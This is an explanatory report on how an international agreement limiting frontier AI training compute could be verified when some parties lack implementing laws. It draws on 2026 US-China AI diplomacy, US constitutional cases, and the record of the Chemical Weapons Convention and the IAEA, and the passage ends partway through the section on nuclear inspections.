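# Verifying an international agreement on frontier AI training when some states lack the laws to carry it out

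## What would a frontier training agreement ask of states?

A frontier training agreement would be a treaty, or a looser pact between governments, to limit or monitor the largest computations used to build artificial intelligence (AI). As of early December 2026, no such agreement exists. Researchers have drafted several, and the United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, though limits on training do not appear in the public accounts of those talks. Any description of how an agreement would work is therefore based on proposals, the record of older treaties, and assumptions.

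All the drafts depend on national law, because companies do most of the training and signing a treaty does not by itself give a government the power to make them report what their computers are doing. Some states would pass the necessary laws quickly and others late or never, and the agreement would have to work for all of them at once.

### Training runs and how to measure them

Current AI models are sets of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training is the computation that sets the weights. Computers run data through the model, compare its output with a target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this on thousands of chips for weeks or months. A frontier training run produces or substantially updates one of the most capable models.

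The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic steps in it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP is an amount; FLOP/s, operations per second, is a rate. For a run on $N$ chips, each with a peak rate $R$, working at a fraction $u$ of that peak for $t$ seconds, the total is

$$C = N \times R \times u \times t$$

Nvidia's H100, a chip used as a standard of comparison for others, has a peak rate of about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A company running 20,000 of them at half that rate would pass $10^{26}$ FLOP after about 117 days, $10^{24}$ after 28 hours, and $10^{22}$ after seventeen minutes. A data centre big enough for ordinary commercial work could therefore break a low limit before an inspector could get there.

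*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals of the preceding two years and found that most of them regulate models above some amount of training compute, meaning the computation used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a regularity known as scaling laws, and more capable models may carry more risk. A compute threshold is a first filter that picks out the runs to examine, but it doesn't show whether the resulting model is dangerous. It is also practical for a treaty because a developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, whereas the model's abilities become clear only afterwards.

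Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's ability. Scaling laws are only observed patterns, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold lets through stronger models each year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. Researchers also disagree on whether to count only pre-training, the long first phase, or to include later refinement and the compute a model uses when answering questions. The thresholds proposed in the review start anywhere from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports above $10^{26}$.

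### Why chips and data centres are the object of control

A 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and others, which Scholefield and colleagues quote, describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Outsiders can find a cluster of thousands of chips because it fills a building and draws a great deal of power. A seller or a government can keep chips from a buyer. Anyone who knows the number and type of chips can use the formula above to work out the most computation they could have done in a month. Algorithms and data are far harder to track and control because they fit on a drive and are easy to copy. Compute is also easier to govern because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

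American export policy already uses this control point. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers certain data centres outside the United States that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), one person familiar with the matter thought the restrictions could delay the Chinese developer Zhipu's next model from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later. At Moonshot, another Chinese developer, the gap between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing. These are predictions by unnamed people, and Chinese firms are working to train on Huawei's chips instead. If they succeed, withholding chips will achieve less, though a large data centre will be as visible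 as before.

A company based in one country can train on machines in another. An agreement therefore needs something from both the home state, where the company that owns or controls the computing is based, and the host state, where the machines are located.

### The reference agreement

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, offers a useful test case: a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each state would have to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and no such run could go ahead unmonitored. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's large runs without limiting their size. The article argues that this makes sense only if neither side expects a short lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A state that did expect this would gain more by concealing its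 runs.

In rough outline, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which are logs in which later changes leave a trace. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly defined reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would request managed access, a visit with agreed limits on what the visitors may see. The parties would agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

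The article considers only two states for simplicity, but acknowledges that a real regime would depend on other states that host chips, cloud services and distributed training. In this report, the "reference agreement" is the same bargain opened to any state that wishes to join, with the FLOP level left unspecified. Extending the bargain to many states is an assumption, and it introduces the problem of missing laws. The two-state version assumes that national law will bind the companies, which would not be a safe assumption with fifty or a hundred parties.

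### A stricter draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, goes much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back AI development, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make smarter-than-human systems safe. The coalition would ban training runs above a "Strict Threshold", which they suggest setting at $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities, while smaller runs would be unrestricted.

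To back this up, the draft prohibits any concentration of more than about 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip; sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Sixteen H100s running at half their peak would need about four years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, so nobody could break the ban in any useful time on an unmonitored cluster of permitted size. They would need only about fifteen days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, so the cluster rule makes the ban much harder to evade than the duty to seek approval. Linking several small clusters would shorten both times.

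The MIRI draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because these would let people do more with less computation, and at first it gives inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. The reference agreement requires a few declarations from a few very large operators, while the MIRI draft would cover even a university department with three or four servers. A state would need much more legislation and many more officials to carry out the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

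Although they differ widely, both texts make a government answer for what other people do on its territory. Whether it promises that no training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP will happen within its borders or that no large run will go undeclared, it is making a promise about companies. It can give orders to its own laboratories, and in some countries an informal request from the right ministry is enough to make a company comply. But if a company refuses or doesn't respond, the government needs a statute that makes the declaration compulsory and the undeclared run an offence. Scher and colleagues assume such powers exist when they list mandatory reporting and domestic police work among the ways to find chips, and "legal prohibitions" as the way to stop research. The full list of laws needed is longer and depends on the text of the agreement.

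### Three kinds of state

Suppose the company in the earlier example, with its 20,000 H100s, is four months from finishing an undeclared run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is above the agreed level.

A company that doesn't declare a training run breaks the law if it operates in a party with enabling law, meaning a state that has joined the agreement and passed legislation to carry it out. That state's national authority, the office that collects declarations and receives inspectors, can demand the logs and order the company to stop the run.

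A party without enabling law has joined the agreement but has not passed the legislation to carry it out. The state is failing in its duty to the other parties, since international law does not accept a missing statute as an excuse, but a company whose training breaks the agreement's rules has done nothing illegal. Officials may ask the company to stop, but if they try to force it, a court may well find that they had no power to do so. Other governments cannot easily tell why the law is missing, because a slow parliament, a ministry that lacks technical staff and a government that never meant to comply all look much the same from abroad.

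A non-party is a state that has not joined the agreement. The state and its companies owe nothing under it, and other states can influence them only from outside, for instance by withholding chips.

Real states will not fit these three descriptions exactly. A legislature might require reports from laboratories but not from cloud providers, or punish false declarations without giving foreign inspectors a right to enter. One training run may also fall under two of the descriptions if the home state and the host state differ, as when a company from a party with full legislation rents machines in a state that has none.

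### Verification and enforcement

Verification means checking whether the parties keep to the agreement. Enforcement means stopping, penalising or deterring a known or suspected breach. A state that openly exceeds the training limit poses no verification problem. Scher and colleagues make this distinction, noting that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones.

Verification starts with a checkable claim. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn the aims of AI governance into such claims, and cautions that the mechanisms for testing them differ in maturity. For the reference agreement, the claim would be something like "no undeclared run above the threshold took place in this state between January and June". The evidence could come from company logs, chip counts, satellite images, power consumption or inspections,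 some of which depend on the host state's law much more than others.

None of them gives certainty, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. The War on the Rocks article describes the negotiations of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which required intrusive inspection. Inspecting AI training could also be intrusive, since one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and a visitor who checks the size of a training run may learn about all of them. If a run is split across several firms or countries,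 each site may appear to comply, and only someone who adds up the records will see the breach.

A state can enforce the agreement against a company through fines, orders or prosecution. States can also enforce it against another state, and Scher and colleagues list diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans before more forceful steps to disrupt a project. Where a state lacks the enabling law, only enforcement between states remains, and the other parties must press a government over something it may have no legal means to stop.

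### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from any of this. In Beijing in May 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng set up the dialogue as part of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry counts their exchange that month as the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

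After Xi's state visit, the White House announced a channel between the US and Chinese governments for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next meeting was due by November. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel. In a November speech, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to compare practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

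It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. It had not yet happened on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged better communication on AI risks and insisted that AI remain under human control. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue. No English-language report of one had been found by early December, but a session may have been held quietly or covered only by the Chinese press.

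The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it on television, but no written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

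An incident channel is also much more limited than the reference agreement. A government can use it to warn others after something has gone wrong, if it knows about the problem and chooses to call. The reference agreement requires governments to give notice before a training run begins, so they must first hear from the company. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, expected the proposed alert system to do little to reduce competition, with companies on both sides still seeking an advantage.

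Trump's position on regulating AI is unclear. VOA quotes him as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. But after speaking with Xi, he said that both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. It is therefore uncertain whether the United States, where much frontier training takes place, would join an agreement, and whether Congress would then pass the laws to carry it out.

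## Which national laws does such an agreement need?

How far a government can pass its treaty duties on to a company depends on its constitution and its statutes.

### How a treaty becomes national law

Constitutions are broadly either monist or dualist. In a monist state, such as the Netherlands, a treaty becomes part of national law once the state ratifies it, and judges can apply it directly. In a dualist state, such as the United Kingdom or India, a treaty binds the government abroad but changes nothing for people and companies at home until the legislature passes a statute. India passed one for the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and opens the chemical industry to inspection. The statute has a schedule of treaty articles that "shall have the force of law", in the copy published by India's National Authority for the CWC.

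Even a monist state would still need legislation for most of the powers described below. A treaty article on declaring large training runs is unlikely to specify which office a company must notify, the deadline, or the fine for failing to declare a run. Most legal systems also forbid judges to punish someone for an act that no law defined as an offence when it took place.

US courts apply some treaties directly, calling them self-executing, and apply others only after Congress has passed a statute. The leading modern case is the US Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, a right under a treaty that the United States ratified in 1969. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had violated this duty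 to 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and had to review their convictions. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas.

Nobody in the case disputed that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States under international law. But under the United Nations Charter, each member only "undertakes to comply" with such judgments, and the majority read that phrase as a promise of future action by the political branches. Congress had not acted, and the president could not turn the promise into domestic law by himself, so the judgment did not stop Texas from executing Medellín that August.

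Courts would probably read an AI agreement in which each party "undertakes to ensure" that companies declare their runs the same way. The president could not demand a laboratory's logs under the treaty alone. He would need a statute, either an existing one that applied or a new one.

### Why a missing law is no excuse

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, contains the general rules for treaties. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not use its internal law to justify a failure to perform. A state that fails to perform because its parliament has repeatedly rejected a data-centre bill is therefore in breach, just as it would be if its government had never drafted one.

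Article 46 provides the one exception to Article 27. It lets a state disown its consent to a treaty if giving that consent broke the state's own rules on who may conclude treaties, but only if the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would have been obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. If a president ratified the agreement without a vote that the constitution plainly required, the next government might have an argument. It would have no such argument if the legislature had only failed to pass the enabling law, because the consent was valid. Under Article 45, a state can lose the argument if it keeps acting as though the treaty were in force.

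A government can avoid the problem by passing the necessary laws before it ratifies. If it ratifies without them, the other parties have a complaint against it, though what they can do about it is a separate question.

### Article VII as a drafting model

Article VII of the CWC is the obvious text to copy, because governments sign the treaty but private companies make most of the world's chemicals. The full text is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and must make it a crime. It must not permit such activity anywhere under its control, and it must apply its criminal law to its nationals abroad. It must also give other parties legal assistance, set up a national authority, protect confidential information, and report its laws to the Organisation for the Prohibition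 of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague.

Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, interprets "not permit" as a duty to act, close to a duty to prevent. On that reading, a government that bans an activity but never checks for violations has not done enough.

Article VII of the CWC would transfer easily to the MIRI draft's ban on large training runs, because it requires each state to forbid its companies from doing anything the state itself may not do. It is harder to apply to the reference agreement, where only governments have a duty to declare runs, so a company that doesn't report a run breaks no duty. The drafters would have to add a clause that obliges each party to make its companies report. The CWC has provisions of this kind outside Article VII.

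Article VII has two other weaknesses as a model. It sets no deadline for passing the laws, and many parties took years. It also leaves each state to work out which powers it needs. VERTIC, a London non-profit that helps governments draft such laws for free, partly fills that gap with its guide *National Implementation Measures*, which calls for criminal offences, licensing, data collection from industry and the ability to host inspections. An AI agreement would need a longer list. No government has agreed to one, so the list below is inferred from chemical practice and the AI drafts.

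### Offences at home and abroad

National law must make it an offence to carry out a training run that breaks the agreement. Otherwise, prosecutors cannot charge a company for such a run, and the company's lawyers can advise it to continue the run.

A national law that defines the offence too narrowly can miss part of what the treaty forbids. The CWC bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on the treaty's lists, so Sims warns against a national law that covers only the listed chemicals. An AI statute that named particular chips would have the same gap within a year or two, as newer chips were released. Because researchers want to revise the compute threshold often, the statute should probably let a minister change it by regulation.

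The offence must also apply to officials. Section 37 of the UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies the act to people in the service of the Crown as it does to everyone else. According to Sims, campaigners won this clause during the public consultation, pointing to similar ones in Australia and Canada. Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* lists a section that rules out official capacity and superior orders as defences. An AI statute without such a clause could leave a defence ministry's own cluster outside the law.

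Conduct abroad is harder to cover. Article VII requires parties to extend their criminal law abroad only to "natural persons" (human beings) of their nationality. If an AI company trained its model through an overseas subsidiary, a law copied from Article VII would let the home state prosecute any of its citizens who worked on the run, but not necessarily the company. An AI statute would have to explicitly cover companies and the foreign subsidiaries they own or control. Otherwise a firm could escape the law by renting machines in another country.

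### Declarations and a chip register

A government needs the power to compel reports, because it can only declare what it knows. In the UK, companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must give the government the information it asks for, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The national authority collects this information from about 350 organisations a year through a secure online database, and sends the OPCW declarations covering the past year's activity and plans for the next. In a state without this power, officials would have to rely on voluntary reports, which firms with something to hide would be the least likely to provide.

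The chemical timetable is too slow for AI. The UK must send its forecasts to the OPCW 60 or 90 days before the calendar year begins, depending on the chemical. The 117-day run in the earlier example could start and finish between two forecasts. An AI law would need to require a separate declaration before each run starts, and another report if the run grows.

Officials also need a way to check declarations. A chip register would record who owns advanced chips above some number, where the chips are, and when they change hands. It would supply $N$ in the formula for total compute. If a company declares a run on 5,000 chips and the register lists 20,000 at the same address, an official knows to ask about the other 15,000. Without a register, the official could not tell that the declaration was incomplete. Scher and colleagues would combine mandatory reporting with supply-chain tracking and power-consumption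 data for this purpose. The nearest counterpart for chemicals is licensing. In 2025 the UK licensed 11 organisations to produce, hold or use the most tightly controlled chemicals.

### Letting foreign inspectors in

National law has to give international inspectors a right to enter private buildings and provide a power to search if the owner refuses. The UK act obliges sites to admit the OPCW, which carried out five routine inspections in the UK in 2025, three of them at industrial plants. Without such a law, a government can invite inspectors into the country, but a company can refuse them entry to its site, and inspectors who went in anyway would be trespassing.

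Inspectors also need immunities, meaning protection from arrest, lawsuits and the seizure of their papers while they do their job. Sims notes that the enabling law should set these out before inspectors arrive. In a state without these protections, a company could ask a court to impound an inspector's laptop, arguing that it holds trade secrets, and the visit would end before the judge ruled.

The company would often have good reason to worry, because a data centre may hold model weights worth billions of dollars, unpublished training methods, and customers' data. The law should therefore punish officials who leak what they learn, and let a site shield information unrelated to the size of a training run. Without these protections, companies will challenge inspections in court, and a judge may well agree with them. But inspectors who have legal immunity could leak secrets without being punished.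 The usual solution is for the international organisation to waive immunity in cases of abuse.

A contract negotiated beforehand could resolve some of the friction over inspections. Under US federal law, a "facility agreement" for a particular chemical site can replace the ordinary inspection procedures. An operator of AI data centres might similarly agree in advance which rooms and logs inspectors may see, and on what equipment.

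### Stopping a run, and what surrounds it

Criminal trials take years, and the example run takes four months. Without the power to halt a run, the worst a company faces is a fine after it already has the model. The authority therefore needs the power to order an immediate halt, with a court review afterwards. The order should also cover checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, because a company that keeps them can resume the run somewhere else.

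Without export controls, a party could supervise every cluster on its own soil and still let traders ship chips to a non-party. Enabling law can be spread across several statutes, and a state may already have some of them. The UK, for example, regulates trade in the most dangerous chemicals through an import order of 1954 and an export act of 2002, alongside the 1996 act.

Article VII does not cover whistleblowers, but the MIRI draft lists them among the ways to find hidden chips. An engineer working on an undeclared run would know things that satellites can't show. She has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and in a state that doesn't protect whistleblowers she could lose her job, be sued, or, if the project is secret, be prosecuted. The law should let her report to the international secretariat as well as to her own government, because that government may be hiding the run.

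All of these powers need an office with money and staff. India's stated reasons for creating its national authority, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, include the need to collect data continuously and on deadline from industrial units across the country. An AI authority might deal with fewer sites, but it would need people who can spot problems in a training log, or declarations would go unread. It would have to compete for those people with the companies it supervises, which pay them very well.

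### Constitutional limits in the United States

A constitution can prevent a legislature from granting every power on the list in full. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. When Congress passed its act to carry out the CWC in 1998, it wrote the inspection rules to comply with this limit.

Under the US Code, federal officials must first ask the owner or operator for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can apply for an administrative warrant. The Code's *Warrants* section requires a judge to issue it promptly once officials swear to certain facts, such as that the convention is in force for the United States. Officials need not suspect the owner of anything. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a breach, the government needs a criminal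 search warrant and so must show probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Code also makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse an inspection that the act authorises.

Applied to AI, these rules would allow routine visits to a declared cluster on an administrative warrant. Undeclared runs matter more but would be harder to search. Officials would have to persuade a judge, and their best evidence might be foreign intelligence that its owners don't want to show to an American court. They could also get a criminal warrant only if Congress had made such runs a crime.

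Short-notice inspections would be a further difficulty. The United States has also accepted an Additional Protocol that gives nuclear inspectors wider access, in some cases at two hours' notice or less. The US Code allows entry in those cases without consent or a warrant, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment permits, which leaves the courts to decide when such entry is constitutional.

The 1998 act contains two more limits that have little to do with the Fourth Amendment. The president may refuse an inspection that he thinks could threaten national security, and inspectors may not send samples to laboratories abroad. If Congress copied these limits into an AI statute, a president could bar inspectors from any cluster also used for military work, and inspectors might have to analyse logs in the United States. Other governments would surely want the same exemptions.

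Federalism sets another limit, as the US Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* showed in 2014. Carol Anne Bond, who lived in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act, which defines a chemical weapon very broadly.

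The Court threw out the conviction. The majority refused to read the act as covering a purely local assault without a clear sign that Congress meant it to. The treaty did not require a federal prosecution either, since Article VII leaves each party to act through its own constitutional processes. Three justices would have held that the treaty power gave the federal government no authority to punish her, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014). The Court did not consider whether Congress could have relied on its power over interstate commerce.

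A commentary in Marquette University Law School's *US Supreme Court Review* (2014) predicted that the ruling would make treaties harder to carry out. Congress must now use extremely clear language to legislate on matters normally left to the states, and the politics of federalism make such language hard to pass. This is probably a small obstacle for the reference agreement. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips and sells its model nationwide engages in interstate commerce, so Congress could regulate it without relying on a treaty. The MIRI draft could face more difficulty because its 16-chip limit would also cover small, purely local clusters.

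### One undeclared run in two states

Suppose the company with 20,000 H100s starts its run on 1 March and declares nothing. At half the chips' peak rate, it will pass $10^{26}$ FLOP on 26 June. The dates that follow are invented and assume that officials and judges work fast.

In a state with all the powers above, the register already shows 20,000 chips at the site. At the end of March, with the run about a quarter done, the secretariat notices that the site is drawing full power although nobody has declared a training run there. It asks the national authority about the site, and the authority demands the company's logs. The company replies that the machines are serving customers. An engineer, whom the law protects, tells the authority otherwise. A judge issues a warrant based on her statement, and foreign inspectors enter the site under the agreed confidentiality rules. On 20 April the authority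 orders the company to stop.

By then the run has used about $4.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than four times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The latest checkpoint may already be a strong model, so the authority seals the checkpoints along with the logs. The company can't ship its chips to a state outside the agreement without an export licence, and trying to finish the run through a foreign subsidiary is a second offence under its home state's law. Prosecutors therefore don't need to rush the case for the first offence.

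If the same company is in a state party with none of these laws, there is no register, though a satellite may have spotted the building. The secretariat writes to the foreign ministry, which has no technical staff and forwards the letter to the company. The company declines to comment. The government invites inspectors, but they cannot enter the building. The engineer says nothing, because her contract forbids it and no statute overrides it.

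Officials determined to stop the run may look for grounds in tax, planning or electricity law. A government with enough influence over the grid operator might succeed, at the risk of losing in court. Otherwise the run finishes on 26 June and the company can copy the weights wherever it likes. If parliament passes the missing statute in July, prosecutors probably still cannot charge anyone for the run, since most constitutions forbid retroactive criminal law.

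## What happened when other verified treaties met missing national laws?

Governments have been joining the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) without the laws to carry it out since it entered into force on 29 April 1997, and inspectors have had to work around the gaps. Their experience is probably the best guide to what inspectors under an AI agreement could expect. The nuclear inspection system instead made inspectors wait when laws were missing. In 2004, the UN Security Council ordered every state to legislate.

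### Counting the chemical laws

The CWC's drafters left at least two years between its opening for signature and its entry into force, partly so that states could pass their laws, according to the US Senate Intelligence Committee. The wait lasted more than four years, and most states still weren't ready. In 2003 only about a third of the parties said they had laws covering all the key areas. That October the parties agreed on an action plan to close the gap, and asked every state to send the OPCW the full text of its laws.

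Since 2013 the OPCW has judged national laws against a set of "initial measures", the minimum for a state that has no chemical weapons and no plant it would have to declare. Such a state needs legal definitions, controls on listed chemicals (with reports of imports and exports), prohibitions and penalties that also apply to its nationals abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a national authority. The OPCW (2021) counted 118 parties with laws covering all of these measures, and the OPCW (2024) counted 128. The figures for 2013 and 2025 come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

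| Year | All initial measures | Some | None reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 107 | 35 | 47 |
| 2021 | 118 | 40 | 35 |
| 2024 | 128 | 36 | 29 |
| 2025 (31 July) | 130 | 36 | 27 |

Since 2013, about two more states a year have completed the full set of laws. The rate since 2021 has been three a year. At the more recent pace, the remaining 63 states would finish in the mid-2040s, almost half a century after the treaty took effect.

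These figures depend on what governments report about themselves. The OPCW sends out a questionnaire each year, and if a state doesn't answer, its old entry generally stands. In 2025, 136 states answered, including only nine of the 27 with no reported laws. Some governments told the OPCW that they didn't have a full picture of their own laws on the subject. The latest rise, from 128 to 130, came after the OPCW reviewed information sent in by the Philippines and Samoa and moved them up, though neither necessarily passed a new act that year.

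States tend to pass bans before the reporting and access laws needed to verify them. In 2025, 153 parties reported a full prohibition on chemical weapons, but only 133 reported complete rules on declaring trade in Schedule 2 chemicals, the middle of the treaty's three lists. A legislature can add a ban to its criminal code in a paragraph, but a reporting duty needs forms, deadlines and staff to read the declarations. Only 118 parties reported full powers to get inspectors into plants. The initial measures leave out those powers because only states with declarable plants need them, so a state can have a perfect score without a law giving inspectors access. The reference agreement on AI would depend mostly on these later reporting and access laws.

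Creating a national authority is easier than giving it legal powers. Every party except Somalia has named one, but 26 of the states that have done so report no implementing law.

Keeping laws up to date has been even harder. Changes to the CWC's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 of the 193 parties had updated their laws or did not need to, and 12 were working on it. The other 99 either had not acted or had not told the OPCW that they had. An AI agreement that revised its compute threshold every few months would leave many national laws permanently out of date, unless those laws adopted each new threshold automatically.

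The OPCW gives mostly mundane reasons for the missing laws. Legislatures have more pressing business, elections bring in ministers who have never heard of the convention, officials change jobs, and some governments have nobody who can write the bill. Of the 27 states without reported laws, 25 say they have a draft, though some drafts have been stuck for years. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned their drafts and will start again.

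The OPCW offers modest legal help. In the year to July 2025, its staff commented on legal texts from six states and brought in four decision-makers from another to persuade them that the law mattered. It is hard to say how much this help or the 2003 action plan achieved. The share of parties with full laws rose from about a third in 2003 to more than half in 2013, but the two counts used different criteria, and the Security Council's order came only six months after the plan, so it may account for some of the rise.

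Helping states with their declarations had a clearer effect. Each party had to submit an initial declaration to the OPCW within 30 days of joining. At the end of 1999, almost 30% of these declarations were still missing. The OPCW's *Consolidated Unclassified Verification Implementation Report* (2003) lists the lack of implementing laws among the most common apparent reasons. In 2000, the OPCW began a project to help states prepare their declarations, and by the end of 2002 it had received 142 of the 147 then due.

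### The United States, 1997 to 2000

The most important late declaration came from the United States. It ratified the CWC on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty entered into force, but had no law that could make chemical companies report to the OPCW or admit its inspectors.

The US government could still open its own sites to inspectors. Leklem (1998) reported in *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency* that in the treaty's first year, inspectors made baseline visits to 35 military or government-related facilities in the United States and continuously monitored three Army chemical weapons destruction sites. About 60 of the OPCW's first 200 or so inspections took place in the United States. But the declaration the United States sent in May 1997 left out commercial plants, so inspectors could not plan routine visits to them.

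A dispute over Iran delayed the bill that would have fixed this. The Senate passed a version in May 1997. In November the House attached its version to sanctions on Russian firms that were helping Iran build missiles, and the Senate held off while the Clinton administration looked for a way to tighten Russian export controls without sanctions. Congress finally included the act in a large spending law, which took effect on 21 October 1998. The chemical industry had backed the treaty throughout. Levy (1999), in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*, blamed the delays on a "bureaucratic logjam" rather than resistance from companies.

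After the act passed, the United States still needed detailed rules, which President Clinton told agencies to write only in June 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) came out on 30 December and gave companies until 30 March 2000 to declare. On 8 May 2000, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000) announced that the data had gone to The Hague. Three years had passed since ratification, about half of them after Congress had acted. A count of states with laws would have included the United States from October 1998, a year and a half before inspectors could make routine visits to American chemical plants.

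The delay annoyed other governments and meant more inspections for some of them. European governments complained that their countries had taken close to 60% of industry inspections in 1998. The OPCW moved some inspections planned for the United States in 1999 to other countries, which caused more resentment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. When the parties negotiated the budget for 2000, some insisted that inspectors visit American plants for the first time before returning to plants elsewhere. Inspectors were also short of work. Levy noted that the OPCW's director-general expected only "a token rate" of industry inspections in the second half of 1999, although inspectors could have managed two or three a week.

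The delay also weakened US influence. The United States suspected Iran of holding chemical weapons and thought India's declaration was incomplete, but it was poorly placed to press either country. One US official told Leklem that the lapse "undercuts our leadership". Several countries reportedly resisted pressure to speed up their own ratification because the United States was late. Most parties had missing or incomplete declarations at the time, but the others had expected the United States to set the example.

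By May 2000 the OPCW had carried out more than 300 industry inspections outside the United States, some of them at plants owned by subsidiaries of American companies. Inspectors could visit an American company's factory abroad if the host state had the necessary laws, but they could not visit the same company's factory at home. A company that trains AI models in several countries could likewise be open to inspection in only some of them.

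Once the rules existed, the system worked fairly well. Goldman, the Commerce Department official in charge, said in 2002 that his office processed more than 700 declarations a year and had hosted 35 inspections since May 2000. But the act's exemptions on challenge inspections and samples remained. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the treaty's supporters worried that other states would copy these exemptions and weaken the convention. Clinton administration officials also disliked them but thought they were unlikely ever to be used.

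### Nuclear inspectors who had to wait

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agency learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state signs separately. The protocol requires states to report on more of their nuclear industry, including factories that make centrifuge parts, and gives inspectors access to places where no nuclear material has been declared.

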